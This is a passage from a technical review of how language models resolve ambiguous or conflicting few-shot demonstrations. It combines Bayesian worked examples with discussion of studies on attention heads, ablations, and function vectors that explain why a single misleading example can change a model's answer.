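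If these heads only represented the length of the list, they should be equally active in both groups, because the lists are equally long. Yang and colleagues found a difference, so the heads' activity does depend on the demonstrations. But the difference may not reflect the strength of the "even" task. In the control prompts, the selected number is sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so the model has to use both numbers, whereas "take the first number" requires only one. Heads that represent a pair might be more active when both numbers matter.

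Longer lists could settle this. With demonstrations like [5,2,7] → 2, a head that represents list length should switch from "duo" to something like "trio", while a head that represents evenness should keep giving the same words. Without such a test, the number experiment is reasonable evidence that ambiguous demonstrations activate the "first" task, but weak evidence that they dilute an "even" signal.

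### When an answer counts as an error

The score of 0% does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake, because both demonstrations in the ambiguous prompt fit "take the first number". If Yang and colleagues had chosen this as the target task, the same answers would have scored 100%, and the "even" heads would have been the competing ones.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of ambiguity from an unclear input in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. If a model is asked whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to answer. In the number-list examples, an input such as [1,6] is clear, but the prompt doesn't specify what to do with it.

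Later research on user requests makes similar distinctions. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several valid interpretations from requests that lack information needed to complete the task. The ambiguous number prompt is the first kind, because either rule gives a complete answer. According to *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), such a request has a single solution only once the user's preferences are added. It gives the example of a question about senior employees, where "seniority" could mean age, rank or time since joining. Without those preferences, an answer can differ from what the user wanted without contradicting the request.

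It is often sensible to answer an ambiguous request with a question. The model cannot do this with Yang and colleagues' prompts, because it has to continue with a number. Even where a model can ask, the scoring may not reward it. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely described tasks, unclear or missing goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. In some of the runs counted as incomplete, the agent had stopped to ask for information it needed.

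A model can also look for a distinguishing example itself if the setting allows it. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models try to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fits. In one exchange, a model proposed 2, 4, 6, wrote that all three numbers had to be even, and then tried 2, 4, 5. This second set helps distinguish between two possible rules because it fits "each number is larger than the last" but violates "all three are even". In the ambiguous number prompt, the model can't test other examples, so it has to choose between the rules on the evidence it has.

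Some of these choices could still be called errors, because people rely on shared expectations when they leave things out, and a model without those expectations will misunderstand them. Tamkin and colleagues gave people two labelled sentences and a third to classify, without telling them which feature of the sentence mattered. On most of the tasks, people got about half of the answers right, which is what guessing would produce. But when the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, they got every answer right. Negation apparently stood out so much that people assumed it was the relevant feature. The models showed no such preference.

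If nearly everyone who saw [2,5] → 2 and [4,3] → 4 thought the rule was to pick the even number, a model that returned the first number would be failing at ordinary communication. Yang and colleagues don't report how people read their prompts. "Take the first number" seems at least as natural a reading as "take the even number", so the 0% is better evidence of which rule the model tends to use than of a failure.

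### A calculation with two rules

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the number prompts. Let $E$ be the rule "take the even number" and $F$ the rule "take the first number", and suppose for simplicity that no other rule is possible. If $D$ stands for all the demonstrations and $d_i$ for demonstration number $i$, then

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(F)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(d_i \mid E)}{P(d_i \mid F)}$$

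The left side gives the odds of "even" against "first" after seeing the demonstrations. The first fraction on the right gives the prior odds, which reflect how plausible each rule seemed before the demonstrations. Each remaining fraction compares how well the two rules predict one demonstration.

Suppose the reasoner initially gives "even" a probability of 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that whoever wrote the demonstrations followed the rule 95% of the time and otherwise took the other number by mistake. The ambiguous demonstration [4,3] → 4 has a probability of 0.95 under both rules. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 even after a thousand such demonstrations.

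The control demonstration [3,4] → 4 fits only "even". Its probability is 0.95 under "even" and 0.05 under "first", where the 4 would have to be a slip. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, so the odds become 19 to 9 in favor of "even".

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Odds of "even" to "first" | Probability of "even" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Two ambiguous | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One ambiguous, one distinguishing | 19 to 9 | 68% |
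| One ambiguous, two distinguishing | 361 to 9 | 98% |

The second row corresponds to Yang and colleagues' ambiguous prompt and the third to their control prompt, in which [2,5] → 2 still fits both rules. If the reasoner always acts on the more probable rule, it will never select the even number in the second row and always select it in the third, which is close to the reported 0% and 94%. Any prior between 5% and 50% would give the same two results as the 10% used here.

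Accuracy can therefore be 0% without the "even" task having disappeared. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes a similar calculation for agents that act in a physical environment. Given an instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and demonstrations that show several habits at once, the agent looks for the most probable preference and acts on it, so it does the same thing whether it gives the alternative a probability of 49% or 1%.

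Given this calculation, the results inside the model look less like a fault. If lexical task heads track how probable each task is, the "even" signal should be weaker in the ambiguous prompt than in the control prompt, and the "first" signal stronger. An ideal reasoner would show the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues describe as dilution. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether a competing task interfered with the model's inference or the model reasonably inferred that the other task was more likely.

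The lists themselves can carry information about the task, contrary to an assumption behind the table. Someone demonstrating "take the even number" has to write lists with exactly one even number, while someone demonstrating "take the first number" could also write [2,4] or [7,5]. If the digits are otherwise random, a list with one even and one odd number in a given order comes up half the time for the even-number task and a quarter of the time for the first-number task.

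Each such list then favours "even" by 2 to 1. Two demonstrations and a query of the same kind together favour it by 8 to 1, which raises its probability from 10% to 47%. A very attentive reader could therefore find some evidence for the even number in a prompt that seems to contain none.

### What models assume by default

When demonstrations are ambiguous, the model's prior determines which task it follows. Si and colleagues measured this prior in two versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They tested the original model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had been further trained to follow instructions.

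In one test by Si and colleagues, every positive text was a film review labelled 1, and every negative text was a restaurant review labelled 0. The labels could stand for either the sentiment or the subject. After 16 examples, the model had to label texts for which the two rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. For each rule, they calculated accuracy as the share of test texts that the model labelled according to that rule. Because there are only two labels and the rules always disagree, the two accuracies add up to 1. By this measure, the 0% for "even" is a 100% preference for "first", provided that the model chose one of the two numbers each time, and neither score counts as a failure until someone specifies which rule they meant.

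Both models were much more likely to label reviews by sentiment than by features like length or the final punctuation mark. For comments that were either toxic or harmless, they showed no clear bias toward toxicity or the alternatives. In other tests, the two models differed. One test used pairs of sentences whose labels fitted two rules: whether the first sentence implied the second, and whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The original model followed the type of text in 87.9% of cases, compared with only 28.7% for text-davinci-002.

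So the same prompt can fail almost completely with one model and work fairly well with another, depending on whether the model's default matches the user's intention. This means the ambiguity of a demonstration doesn't determine which of the competing tasks a model performs. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could mislead one model but not another. Experiments on ambiguous prompts therefore need a baseline for each model, such as its choice between the two tasks when no demonstration favours either.

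### How much one clear example helps

In the calculation above, a single distinguishing demonstration was enough to make the intended rule the more likely one, despite its prior of 10%. Si and colleagues tested whether real models respond like this by replacing half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. With the same 5% rate of slips, eight such examples would favour the intended rule by about 17 billion to 1, which should outweigh almost any prior against it.

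The models moved far less than that. These are the results for text-davinci-002 on the sentence pairs, when the intended rule was not whether one sentence implied the other but something else:

| Intended rule | Followed with ambiguous examples only | Followed with eight distinguishing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government document or fiction | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Words shared between the sentences | 39.2% | 51.9% |
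| Length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 34.7% | 35.4% |

For negation, the eight examples had almost no effect. Stating the rule in an instruction instead, with all 16 examples still ambiguous, raised the figure to 63.4%. The model could evidently apply the rule to some extent when told it, but didn't learn it from the examples. Instructions worked much less well on the original model, and averaged over all the alternative rules, they made it slightly worse.

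Tamkin and colleagues found a similar shortfall with a simpler test. Each sentence had two features, such as whether it mentioned a person and whether it took place indoors, and one of them determined its label, X or Y. People and models saw up to 20 labelled sentences. The researchers compared both people and models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which guesses until the examples rule out one of the features and is always right from then on.

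If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has a 50% chance of distinguishing them, so five sentences would leave the task ambiguous only one time in 16. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants, but all models performed well below the ideal.

These are old models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may well make better use of examples. Replacing one ambiguous demonstration with a distinguishing one raised its accuracy on the number lists from 0% to 94%. Perhaps "even" and "first" are also so familiar that the model only has to recognise them. Si and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations may partly consist of selecting a task the model already knows. But such a large jump is also a reason to take seriously the simpler explanation that the model repeated the position from the latest demonstration.

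How well a model resolves ambiguity seems to depend on its training. Tamkin and colleagues trained davinci further on just 272 prompts from four of their six tasks. In these prompts, the early examples were ambiguous and later ones made the task clear. On the other two tasks, davinci then caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The same amount of training on unambiguous prompts did not improve its performance. So the model had to learn to use later examples to choose between features, and its mistakes on ambiguous prompts were not simply due to an inability to recognise those features.

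### Whether "America" is a mistake

Unlike the ambiguous number prompt, the product prompt has demonstrations that rule out the second task. It contains "Siri: Apple" as well as the missile, and under the rule "name the country", the answer for Siri would have been "America". Only "name the producer" fits both demonstrations, so "America" is a wrong answer for the Bluesmobile, whereas 1 is a defensible answer for [1,6].

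The Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion if the missile is neutral, meaning that "North Korea" is equally probable under the producer rule and the country rule. If the two rules start with equal odds and "Apple" is 19 times as probable under the producer rule as under the country rule, the producer rule ends up with a probability of 95%. A model that still names the country has not made good use of the first demonstration.

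But the missile may favor the country rule, because most products in such a list come from companies and a state would be a surprising producer. If "North Korea" is 20 times as probable under the country rule as under the producer rule, the two demonstrations nearly cancel out, and the probability of the producer rule falls to 49%. The missile would then work almost like a demonstration that contradicts the others, and "America" would be an understandable guess.

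One could get the missing number from the model by asking it to complete "The company that produces Hwasong-6 is" and "The country that Hwasong-6 comes from is", and comparing the probabilities it gives to "North Korea". The order of the demonstrations is also worth testing, because the missile comes last in the printed prompt. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods. If "Hwasong-6: North Korea; Siri: Apple; Bluesmobile:" led to "Dodge", the missile's position would have contributed at least as much to the original error as its ambiguity did.

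## One wrong example among several correct ones

A demonstration like "Hwasong-6: North Korea" leaves the user's intent open to debate. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts where the intent is much clearer. Most demonstrations follow one rule, one contradicts them by following another, and the model should follow the majority.

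### Hidden operators and invented words

In the Operator Induction task, a question mark replaces the operator in a calculation, and the model must work out whether it means plus, minus or times. One example prompt lists 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and ends with the unsolved 6 ? 3. Three of the demonstrations use addition, but 7 ? 2 = 5 uses subtraction. The model's answer shows which operator it applied, because adding gives 9, subtracting gives 3 and multiplying gives 18.

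The other task, Fake Word Inference, uses invented words. In one prompt, "zandolex vundelka" means purple sheep, "zandolex plintovar" means purple scarf and "zandolex thovaline" means purple flower, but "zandolex glemorax" means blue hat. The model must then say what color "zandolex frivenmox" is.

A model can't do either task from memory. Without demonstrations, the models got 3 to 8% of the invented words right and 32 to 42% of the arithmetic queries, which is about what guessing among three operators would give. With four correct demonstrations, they got 82 to 99% right on both tasks.

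To create a conflict, Jiao and colleagues took a prompt with only correct demonstrations and changed the output of one of them. They did this at each position in turn. With four demonstrations, this gave 720 comparisons in arithmetic and 1,200 with invented words. The two prompts in each comparison differ only in the corrupted output, so it must be the cause of any systematic loss of accuracy. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters.

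### Errors that follow the minority

One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 58 points, in Operator Induction. Models still lost accuracy with eight demonstrations, when the other seven were correct.

One wrong example would barely lower an ideal reasoner's confidence in the correct operator. If slips occur at the 5% rate used in the calculation with number lists, and are split evenly between the two wrong operators, each demonstration favors its own operator over either alternative by 0.95 to 0.025, or 38 to 1. Three additions and one subtraction then give odds of 38², or 1,444 to 1, for addition over subtraction. With seven additions and one subtraction, the odds are about 3 billion to 1. So these answers are errors, unlike the answers to Yang and colleagues' ambiguous number prompts.

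The corrupted prompt also has one fewer correct demonstration, but that can't explain much of the loss. Qwen3-0.6B scored 88% in Operator Induction with either six or eight correct demonstrations, and Qwen3-4B scored 100% with both. Since removing two correct demonstrations didn't lower either model's score, the harm must come from the corrupted demonstration itself.

A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model followed a second rule. According to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), even correctly labeled demonstrations can mislead a model if their inputs are written differently from the query. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked at queries that the model answered correctly before the corruption and wrongly after it. In Operator Induction, the corrupted operator accounted for 81% of these errors in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

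If the corrupted demonstration had only confused the models, their errors should have been more scattered, with some arithmetic slips and some uses of the third operator, which appears in none of the demonstrations. A model that dropped the right operator and picked one of the other two at random would choose the one in the corrupted demonstration half the time. Both figures are above this 50% baseline, which suggests that the minority rule competed with the majority rule, though the baseline makes the 71% less striking than it looks.

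The scoring adds some uncertainty. The prompts told the models to think step by step, and Qwen3 ran in a mode that produces long reasoning, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. If the scoring program found no marked final answer, it took a number after an equals sign or, failing that, the last number in the text. A response that reached the limit while the model was still trying out "6 − 3 = 3" could therefore count as an answer by subtraction. Conflicting demonstrations probably lengthen the reasoning, so it would be useful to know how often this happened.

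### Both rules inside the model

Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each operator at each layer to detect whether any demonstration used that operator. Half of the 600 training prompts contained it, in one to four of the four demonstrations. When every demonstration followed the correct rule, the probes gave high confidence to that rule and low confidence to the others. When one demonstration was corrupted, confidence in the corrupted rule rose well above the baseline, and confidence in the correct rule also stayed above it. Both signals emerged mainly in early to middle layers, roughly layers 5 to 20.

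This is weak evidence that the model was considering two tasks. The probes were trained to identify an operator from a single demonstration, so they should succeed on any model that keeps track of what each line of the prompt contains, and the model may not use that information when it chooses an answer.

The logit lens gives a better idea of what the model is about to output. To apply it, the researchers replaced the query with "What mathematical operation does ? represent?" and offered plus, minus and multiplication as choices. None of these words had appreciable probability in the early layers. In the late layers, the probability of the word for the correct rule rose when all demonstrations were correct, and the probabilities of the words for both rules rose when one demonstration was corrupted. The word for the corrupted rule, "minus", stayed at 0.000 on the clean prompts, so listing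 it among the choices wasn't enough to raise its probability.

These are the values for three of the late layers, with a calculated column added:

| Layer | Correct rule, clean prompt | Correct rule, one corruption | Corrupted rule, one corruption | Correct rule if only the corrupted rule's score had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest shown | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 | 0.414 |
| Third-latest shown | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.221 |
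| Fifth-latest shown | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.439 |

The last column helps separate the two senses of dilution. All the probabilities add up to 1, so if "minus" gains, "plus" must lose, even if the model's score for "plus" hasn't changed. If the corrupted rule goes from zero to a probability of $q$ and no other score changes, the probability of the correct rule falls from $p$ to

$$p' = p\,(1 - q)$$

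In the latest layer, this predicts a fall to 0.414, close to the actual 0.393. Almost all of the loss there could be relative, meaning that the correct rule is as strong as before but now competes with another. In the third-latest layer, the correct rule fell to 0.051, far below the predicted 0.221, so its own signal weakened relative to the rest of the vocabulary. In the fifth-latest layer, it fell less than predicted. The published values appear to be averages over prompts, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but neither sense of dilution fits all three layers.

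The correct rule stays ahead of the corrupted one in each of these layers, so the averages alone don't explain the wrong answers.

Rewording the query also changes what the lens measures. In the original prompt, "minus" would name the task and "3" would be the answer, but in the reworded prompt "minus" is an answer, so a component that promotes it is closer to a retrieval head than to a lexical task head. The models also had to answer the reworded question immediately, whereas the errors in the behavioral test came after written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning might change an initial "minus" to the correct answer, or an initially correct answer to "minus".

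### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that the errors arise in two stages. First, some attention heads, which they call vulnerability heads, bring the corrupted evidence into the computation. Later heads, which they call susceptible heads, then fail to resolve the conflict in favor of the majority. They define a score for each type of head.

The vulnerability score starts from the fact that the same corruption did more damage at some positions than at others. Unequal attention to demonstrations can be useful when some are more informative, but here they all carry equal evidence. For a given head and demonstration $p$, let $A_p$ be the average attention that the head gives to the tokens of that demonstration while processing the query. The second ingredient is how much the head's output $a$ changes when that demonstration is corrupted:

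$$S_p = \frac{\lVert a^{\text{corrupt}} - a^{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}{\lVert a^{\text{clean}} \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The vulnerability score is $A_p \times S_p$, so a head scores high only if it attends strongly to a demonstration and also reacts strongly to its corruption.

$S_p$ detects a change in the direction of a head's output, unlike the output's length, which Yang and colleagues used. But it doesn't show what changed. Corrupting 7 ? 2 = 9 into 7 ? 2 = 5 changes a digit as well as the rule, so the output of a head that only tracks digits would change too. Replacing the whole line with another correct addition would show how much of the change is due to the digits.

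The susceptibility score measures a head's direct effect on the output. Let $c$ be the amount that the head adds to the score of the word for the correct rule, and $r$ the amount it adds for the corrupted rule. Then

$$\text{susceptibility} = (c - r)_{\text{clean}} - (c - r)_{\text{corrupt}}$$

In an invented example, a head adds 3 to "plus" and 1 to "minus" on a clean prompt, and 2 to each on a corrupted one. Its preference for "plus" falls from 2 to 0, so its susceptibility is 2. A head that went from 3 and 1 to 3 and 3 would get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether support for "plus" fell or support for "minus" rose.

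In Qwen3-4B, the susceptible heads were concentrated in the last layers, and most of the vulnerability heads came before layer 30. The model has 36 layers, so some heads in the supposedly early stage may be quite late. The method also partly explains the position of the susceptible heads. An early head mostly affects the answer through later layers, so it can score low on direct effect even if it matters a great deal.

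There is some evidence that the late heads react to something the vulnerability heads pass on. In Qwen3-4B, masking vulnerability heads reduced the susceptibility of late heads such as L30 H29 and L31 H5 more than masking random heads did.

### What happens without these heads

To test whether the heads contribute to the errors, Jiao and colleagues ablated the five, eight or ten highest-scoring ones and measured accuracy on corrupted Operator Induction prompts. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent:

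| Model | Ablated heads | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | vulnerability | 1.58 | 4.91 | 8.49 |
| | susceptible | 10.33 | 8.41 | 8.21 |
| | random | −0.85 | −2.34 | −4.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | vulnerability | 1.94 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| | susceptible | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| | random | −0.44 | −2.07 | −4.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | vulnerability | −0.03 | 11.12 | 8.21 |
| | susceptible | 0.93 | 4.34 | 1.33 |
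| | random | −0.67 | −2.15 | −4.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vulnerability | 3.89 | 4.63 | 1.97 |
| | susceptible | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| | random | −0.93 | −2.56 | −4.92 |

The paper's summary gives the improvement as over 10%, but only two of the 24 results for the selected heads reach that level, and the average of all 24 is just under 4%. These gains are also relative, so a 10% gain would raise a model's score on corrupted prompts from 60% to 66%. The results are still more convincing than their size suggests, because removing random heads as a control always lowered accuracy, while removing the selected ones raised it in all but one case.

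Jiao and colleagues don't report a control that applies the same ablations to prompts whose demonstrations are all correct. The largest gains were in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B, which also made mistakes on those prompts, scoring 88% and 75% with eight demonstrations. If ablating these heads also improved those scores, part of the gain would be unrelated to conflict.

An earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), did include this check. The researchers gave models text classification tasks with consistently false labels, such as labelling every positive review negative. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the false label that the demonstrations implied, which again looks like imitation of a rule and not random error. The researchers also found what they called false induction heads, which are attention heads in the later layers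 that attend to the false labels of similar examples and promote those labels. Setting five of these heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations, averaged over 14 datasets, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the demonstrations were correct.

Halawi and colleagues also found that, on a simple test dataset, the five heads raised the false label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with roughly zero for random heads. This suggests that ablating the heads helped by removing support for a specific wrong answer, a link for which Jiao and colleagues' experiment provides weaker evidence. But the models in Halawi and colleagues' study could already classify reviews, so the false demonstrations competed with prior knowledge. When half of the labels were correct, which is closer to a conflict between demonstrations, ablating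 the five heads closed only 15.1% of the gap.

In both studies, the ablations are causal evidence that certain heads contribute to the errors, but it is less clear whether those heads represent a competing task. Half of the 20 most susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were the same for arithmetic and invented words. Ablating the top ten heads found with invented words also improved accuracy in Operator Induction by 3.80% on average, slightly more than the 3.2% from ablating the top ten found with Operator Induction. In the "zandolex" prompt, the task is to name a color whichever demonstration the model follows, and only the answer changes from purple to blue. Heads whose removal helps in both tasks may promote whatever the wrong demonstration suggests, whether an operator or a color. The competition would then be between possible outputs, and not necessarily between task representations.

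Jiao and colleagues decided against using activation patching to find susceptible heads. They argue that restoring a clean activation in a head that encodes the conflict removes the conflict, so the test would wrongly identify that head as one that resolves it. Restoring clean activations in the vulnerability heads would still help test whether the competing rule causes the error, much like the earlier suggestion for the country heads.

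### Larger models

The four models are small, and a more capable one might ignore the wrong example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, tested larger models on similar problems, including addition in unfamiliar number bases. In base 8, 15 + 14 is 31, but a corrupted example would give the decimal result, 29. The model saw ten examples, was told that some might be wrong, and had to write a program that gave the right result on ten new sums.

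With one decimal example among the ten, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 96% to 83% in base 8 and from 81.5% to 67.5% in base 9. Taking a majority vote over several attempts reduced the losses to 6 points in base 8 and 3 in base 9. So a single bad example lowered accuracy even in a much larger model that had been given a warning. However, models add in decimal by default, so the corrupted example had an advantage that subtraction doesn't have in Operator Induction.

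In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that more recent models can also follow misleading demonstrations. In their prompts, all the demonstrations follow the same pseudoscientific rule, and the wording hints that the rule is someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision. The model should answer according to established knowledge. Among answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the facts in 55% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 14%. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of factual answers fell from 27.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 24.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model, although the larger model was much better at learning from ordinary demonstrations.

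No demonstration in those prompts supports the correct answer, so the results don't show whether a current frontier model would follow one subtraction among seven additions. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could repeat the behavioral part of Jiao and colleagues' experiment, which needs only the model's answers, but finding and ablating the heads requires the model's weights.

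## How separate examples combine into one task signal

Jiao and colleagues found that a single wrong demonstration can change a model's answer even when several correct ones surround it. Its influence depends on how the model combines all the demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the function vector for a whole prompt is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its individual demonstrations. A demonstration that points partly to another task would therefore pull the sum away from the target task, which is a simple mechanism for dilution. But the heads that build the vector attend more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones, which counteracts dilution.

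Todd and colleagues averaged their function vectors over many prompts, which hides the effect of any single demonstration. Wang and colleagues instead computed a vector for each prompt by adding the outputs of the function-vector heads at the prompt's last token. They chose these heads with Todd and colleagues' procedure, which gave 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B. They studied six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the results below come from Gemma 2 2B.

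### One vector for each demonstration

To find out what a single demonstration contributes, Wang and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to anything except that demonstration and the query. They then added up the outputs of the same heads as before. A prompt with five demonstrations gives five such vectors, $v_1$ to $v_5$. The researchers looked for the weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the whole prompt's function vector, $v_{\text{FV}}$:

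$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and stays the same across a batch of prompts. If the third demonstration has a weight of 0.2, it has that weight whether it is about Greece or Korea. An earlier method, from *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024), also extracts one vector per demonstration but weights them all equally by taking their average.

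Wang and colleagues measured the fit with cosine similarity and $R^2$. The cosine is 1 if the reconstructed vector points in the same direction as the real one, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the real vectors that the reconstruction accounts for. With three or five demonstrations, the mean cosine was at least 0.925 and the mean $R^2$ at least 0.875.

This result may look inevitable, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum by construction. For the last token, a head computes a query vector $q$ (not to be confused with the query at the end of the prompt). For each token it can attend to, it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

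$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The match between the query vector $q$ and a token's key determines how much attention the token gets, and its value is the information that the head carries to the last token. Blocking one demonstration changes the attention $\alpha_i$ on all the others. It can also change $q$, which depends on what earlier layers have brought to the last token. So vectors extracted separately don't necessarily add up to the vector from the full prompt, and they are even less likely to do so if the weights are the same for every prompt.

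Part of the fit doesn't depend on the particular demonstrations. As a control, the researchers shuffled the vectors between prompts, so that the sum for one prompt used demonstrations from others. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. Prompts for the same task evidently share much of their function vector, perhaps including the task itself. When the researchers scrambled the directions of the vectors, the fit fell to roughly zero.

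A close fit could still miss whatever makes the model do the task, so Wang and colleagues also injected the reconstructed vectors into prompts without demonstrations. They report that these vectors reached at least 97% of the accuracy of the real function vectors. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, the figure ranged from 82% to 112%.

Injection can also give a misleading result, because a vector for the wrong task can seem to work if its answers are sometimes right. A forum post, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors meant to make Llama-3.2-3B shift a month by a given number of months. Injecting them tripled the model's accuracy, but they encoded "name a month next to this one".

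### A numerical example of dilution

Suppose the target task is to give the past tense, and a prompt contains "make: made", "buy: bought" and "let: let". The first two demonstrations clearly show the task, but the third is ambiguous because it also fits the task "copy the word".

Let each demonstration's vector consist of two numbers, its strength for "past tense" and its strength for "copy". A clear demonstration gives (10, 0) and the ambiguous one gives (6, 4). If the weights are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, with the largest on the last demonstration, the sum is

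$$0.25\,(10, 0) + 0.30\,(10, 0) + 0.45\,(6, 4) = (8.2,\ 1.8)$$

The table compares this with a prompt whose demonstrations are all clear, and with a model that moves most of its attention to the clear ones:

| Prompt | Weights | Past tense | Copy | Past tense as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clear demonstrations | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Third demonstration ambiguous | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 82% |
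| Same prompt, attention moved | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 96% |

In the second row, the past-tense signal is weaker in absolute size and relative to its competitor. Moving attention to the clear demonstrations restores most of the signal.

The choice of (6, 4), which gives a cosine of 0.83 between a clear and an ambiguous demonstration, has some support. When Wang and colleagues compared average function vectors from all-clear and all-ambiguous prompts, the cosine was typically well above 0.6 and often above 0.8. However, some of that similarity may come from features unrelated to the task, such as the answer format, so the target task's real share may be smaller.

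The past tense stays ahead in every row. If all the vectors are equally strong, the ambiguous demonstration has a share $s$ of the total weight, and a share $c$ of its signal goes to the competing task, then the competing task's share of the sum is

$$s \times c$$

This can exceed one half only if $s$ and $c$ both do. So the ambiguous demonstration would have to carry more weight than all the clear ones combined and also favour the competing task. Addition therefore explains a weakened target signal more easily than a wrong answer. A small competing signal could produce an error only in combination with something else, such as a default tendency to copy or later layers that react strongly to small differences. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether tasks compete in those later layers.

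### More attention to clear demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested five tasks with ambiguous demonstrations:

| Target task | Ambiguous demonstration | Also fits | Clear demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | let: let | copying | make: made |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂: 堂 | copying | 卫: 衛 |
| English to Japanese | university: 大学 | English to Chinese | onion: 玉ねぎ |
| English to French | menu: menu | copying | soldier: soldat |
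| Capitalising a word | Jupiter: Jupiter | copying | indigo: Indigo |

The prompts had about two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one, with two clear ones in prompts of five and three in prompts of ten. A clear demonstration such as "make: made" rules out copying, so the target task is the only one that fits the whole prompt.

There is some evidence that the competing task causes errors on such prompts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), an earlier study of the same Gemma model by Bakalova and colleagues, found that the wrong answers to ambiguous past-tense prompts were mostly copies of the query word.

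Wang and colleagues first measured how much attention each demonstration gets when the model processes it in isolation. They blocked attention between demonstrations but let the last token attend to all of them. When every demonstration was clear, later ones generally got more attention. For five country–capital pairs, the attention weights were 0.12, 0.14, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.22. On the Chinese task, where only the second and fourth demonstrations were clear, the weights were 0.12, 0.21, 0.13, 0.23 and 0.15. Four of the other models also gave more attention to the clear demonstrations. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, did not. It gave the clear demonstrations 0.12 each and the others 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09.

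To test whether the keys cause this preference, the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones in other prompts for the same task. The replacements had the same number of tokens, so nothing changed position. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Giving clear demonstrations the keys of ambiguous ones had a similar effect. So a demonstration's key contains something that affects how much attention the demonstration gets, even when the model has processed that demonstration alone.

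The researchers then let the demonstrations attend to earlier ones again, as they do in an ordinary run. On past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the share of attention on the three clear ones rose from 32% to 61%. To measure how concentrated attention is in general, Wang and colleagues used normalised entropy:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $p_i$ is demonstration $i$'s share of the attention on all $n$ demonstrations. The value is 1 if they all get equal attention and 0 if one gets everything. On ambiguous tasks, context between the demonstrations lowered it by an average of about 0.08 to 0.15, according to Wang and colleagues, although their published values for Gemma 2 2B give slightly smaller averages of 0.07 to 0.12.

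When all the demonstrations were clear, context instead shifted attention towards earlier demonstrations, and entropy stayed above 0.95. For ten country–capital pairs, the average position of the attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 of an even split. Without this shift, a misleading demonstration would have the most influence if it came last, as "Hwasong-6: North Korea" does in Yang and colleagues' printed prompt.

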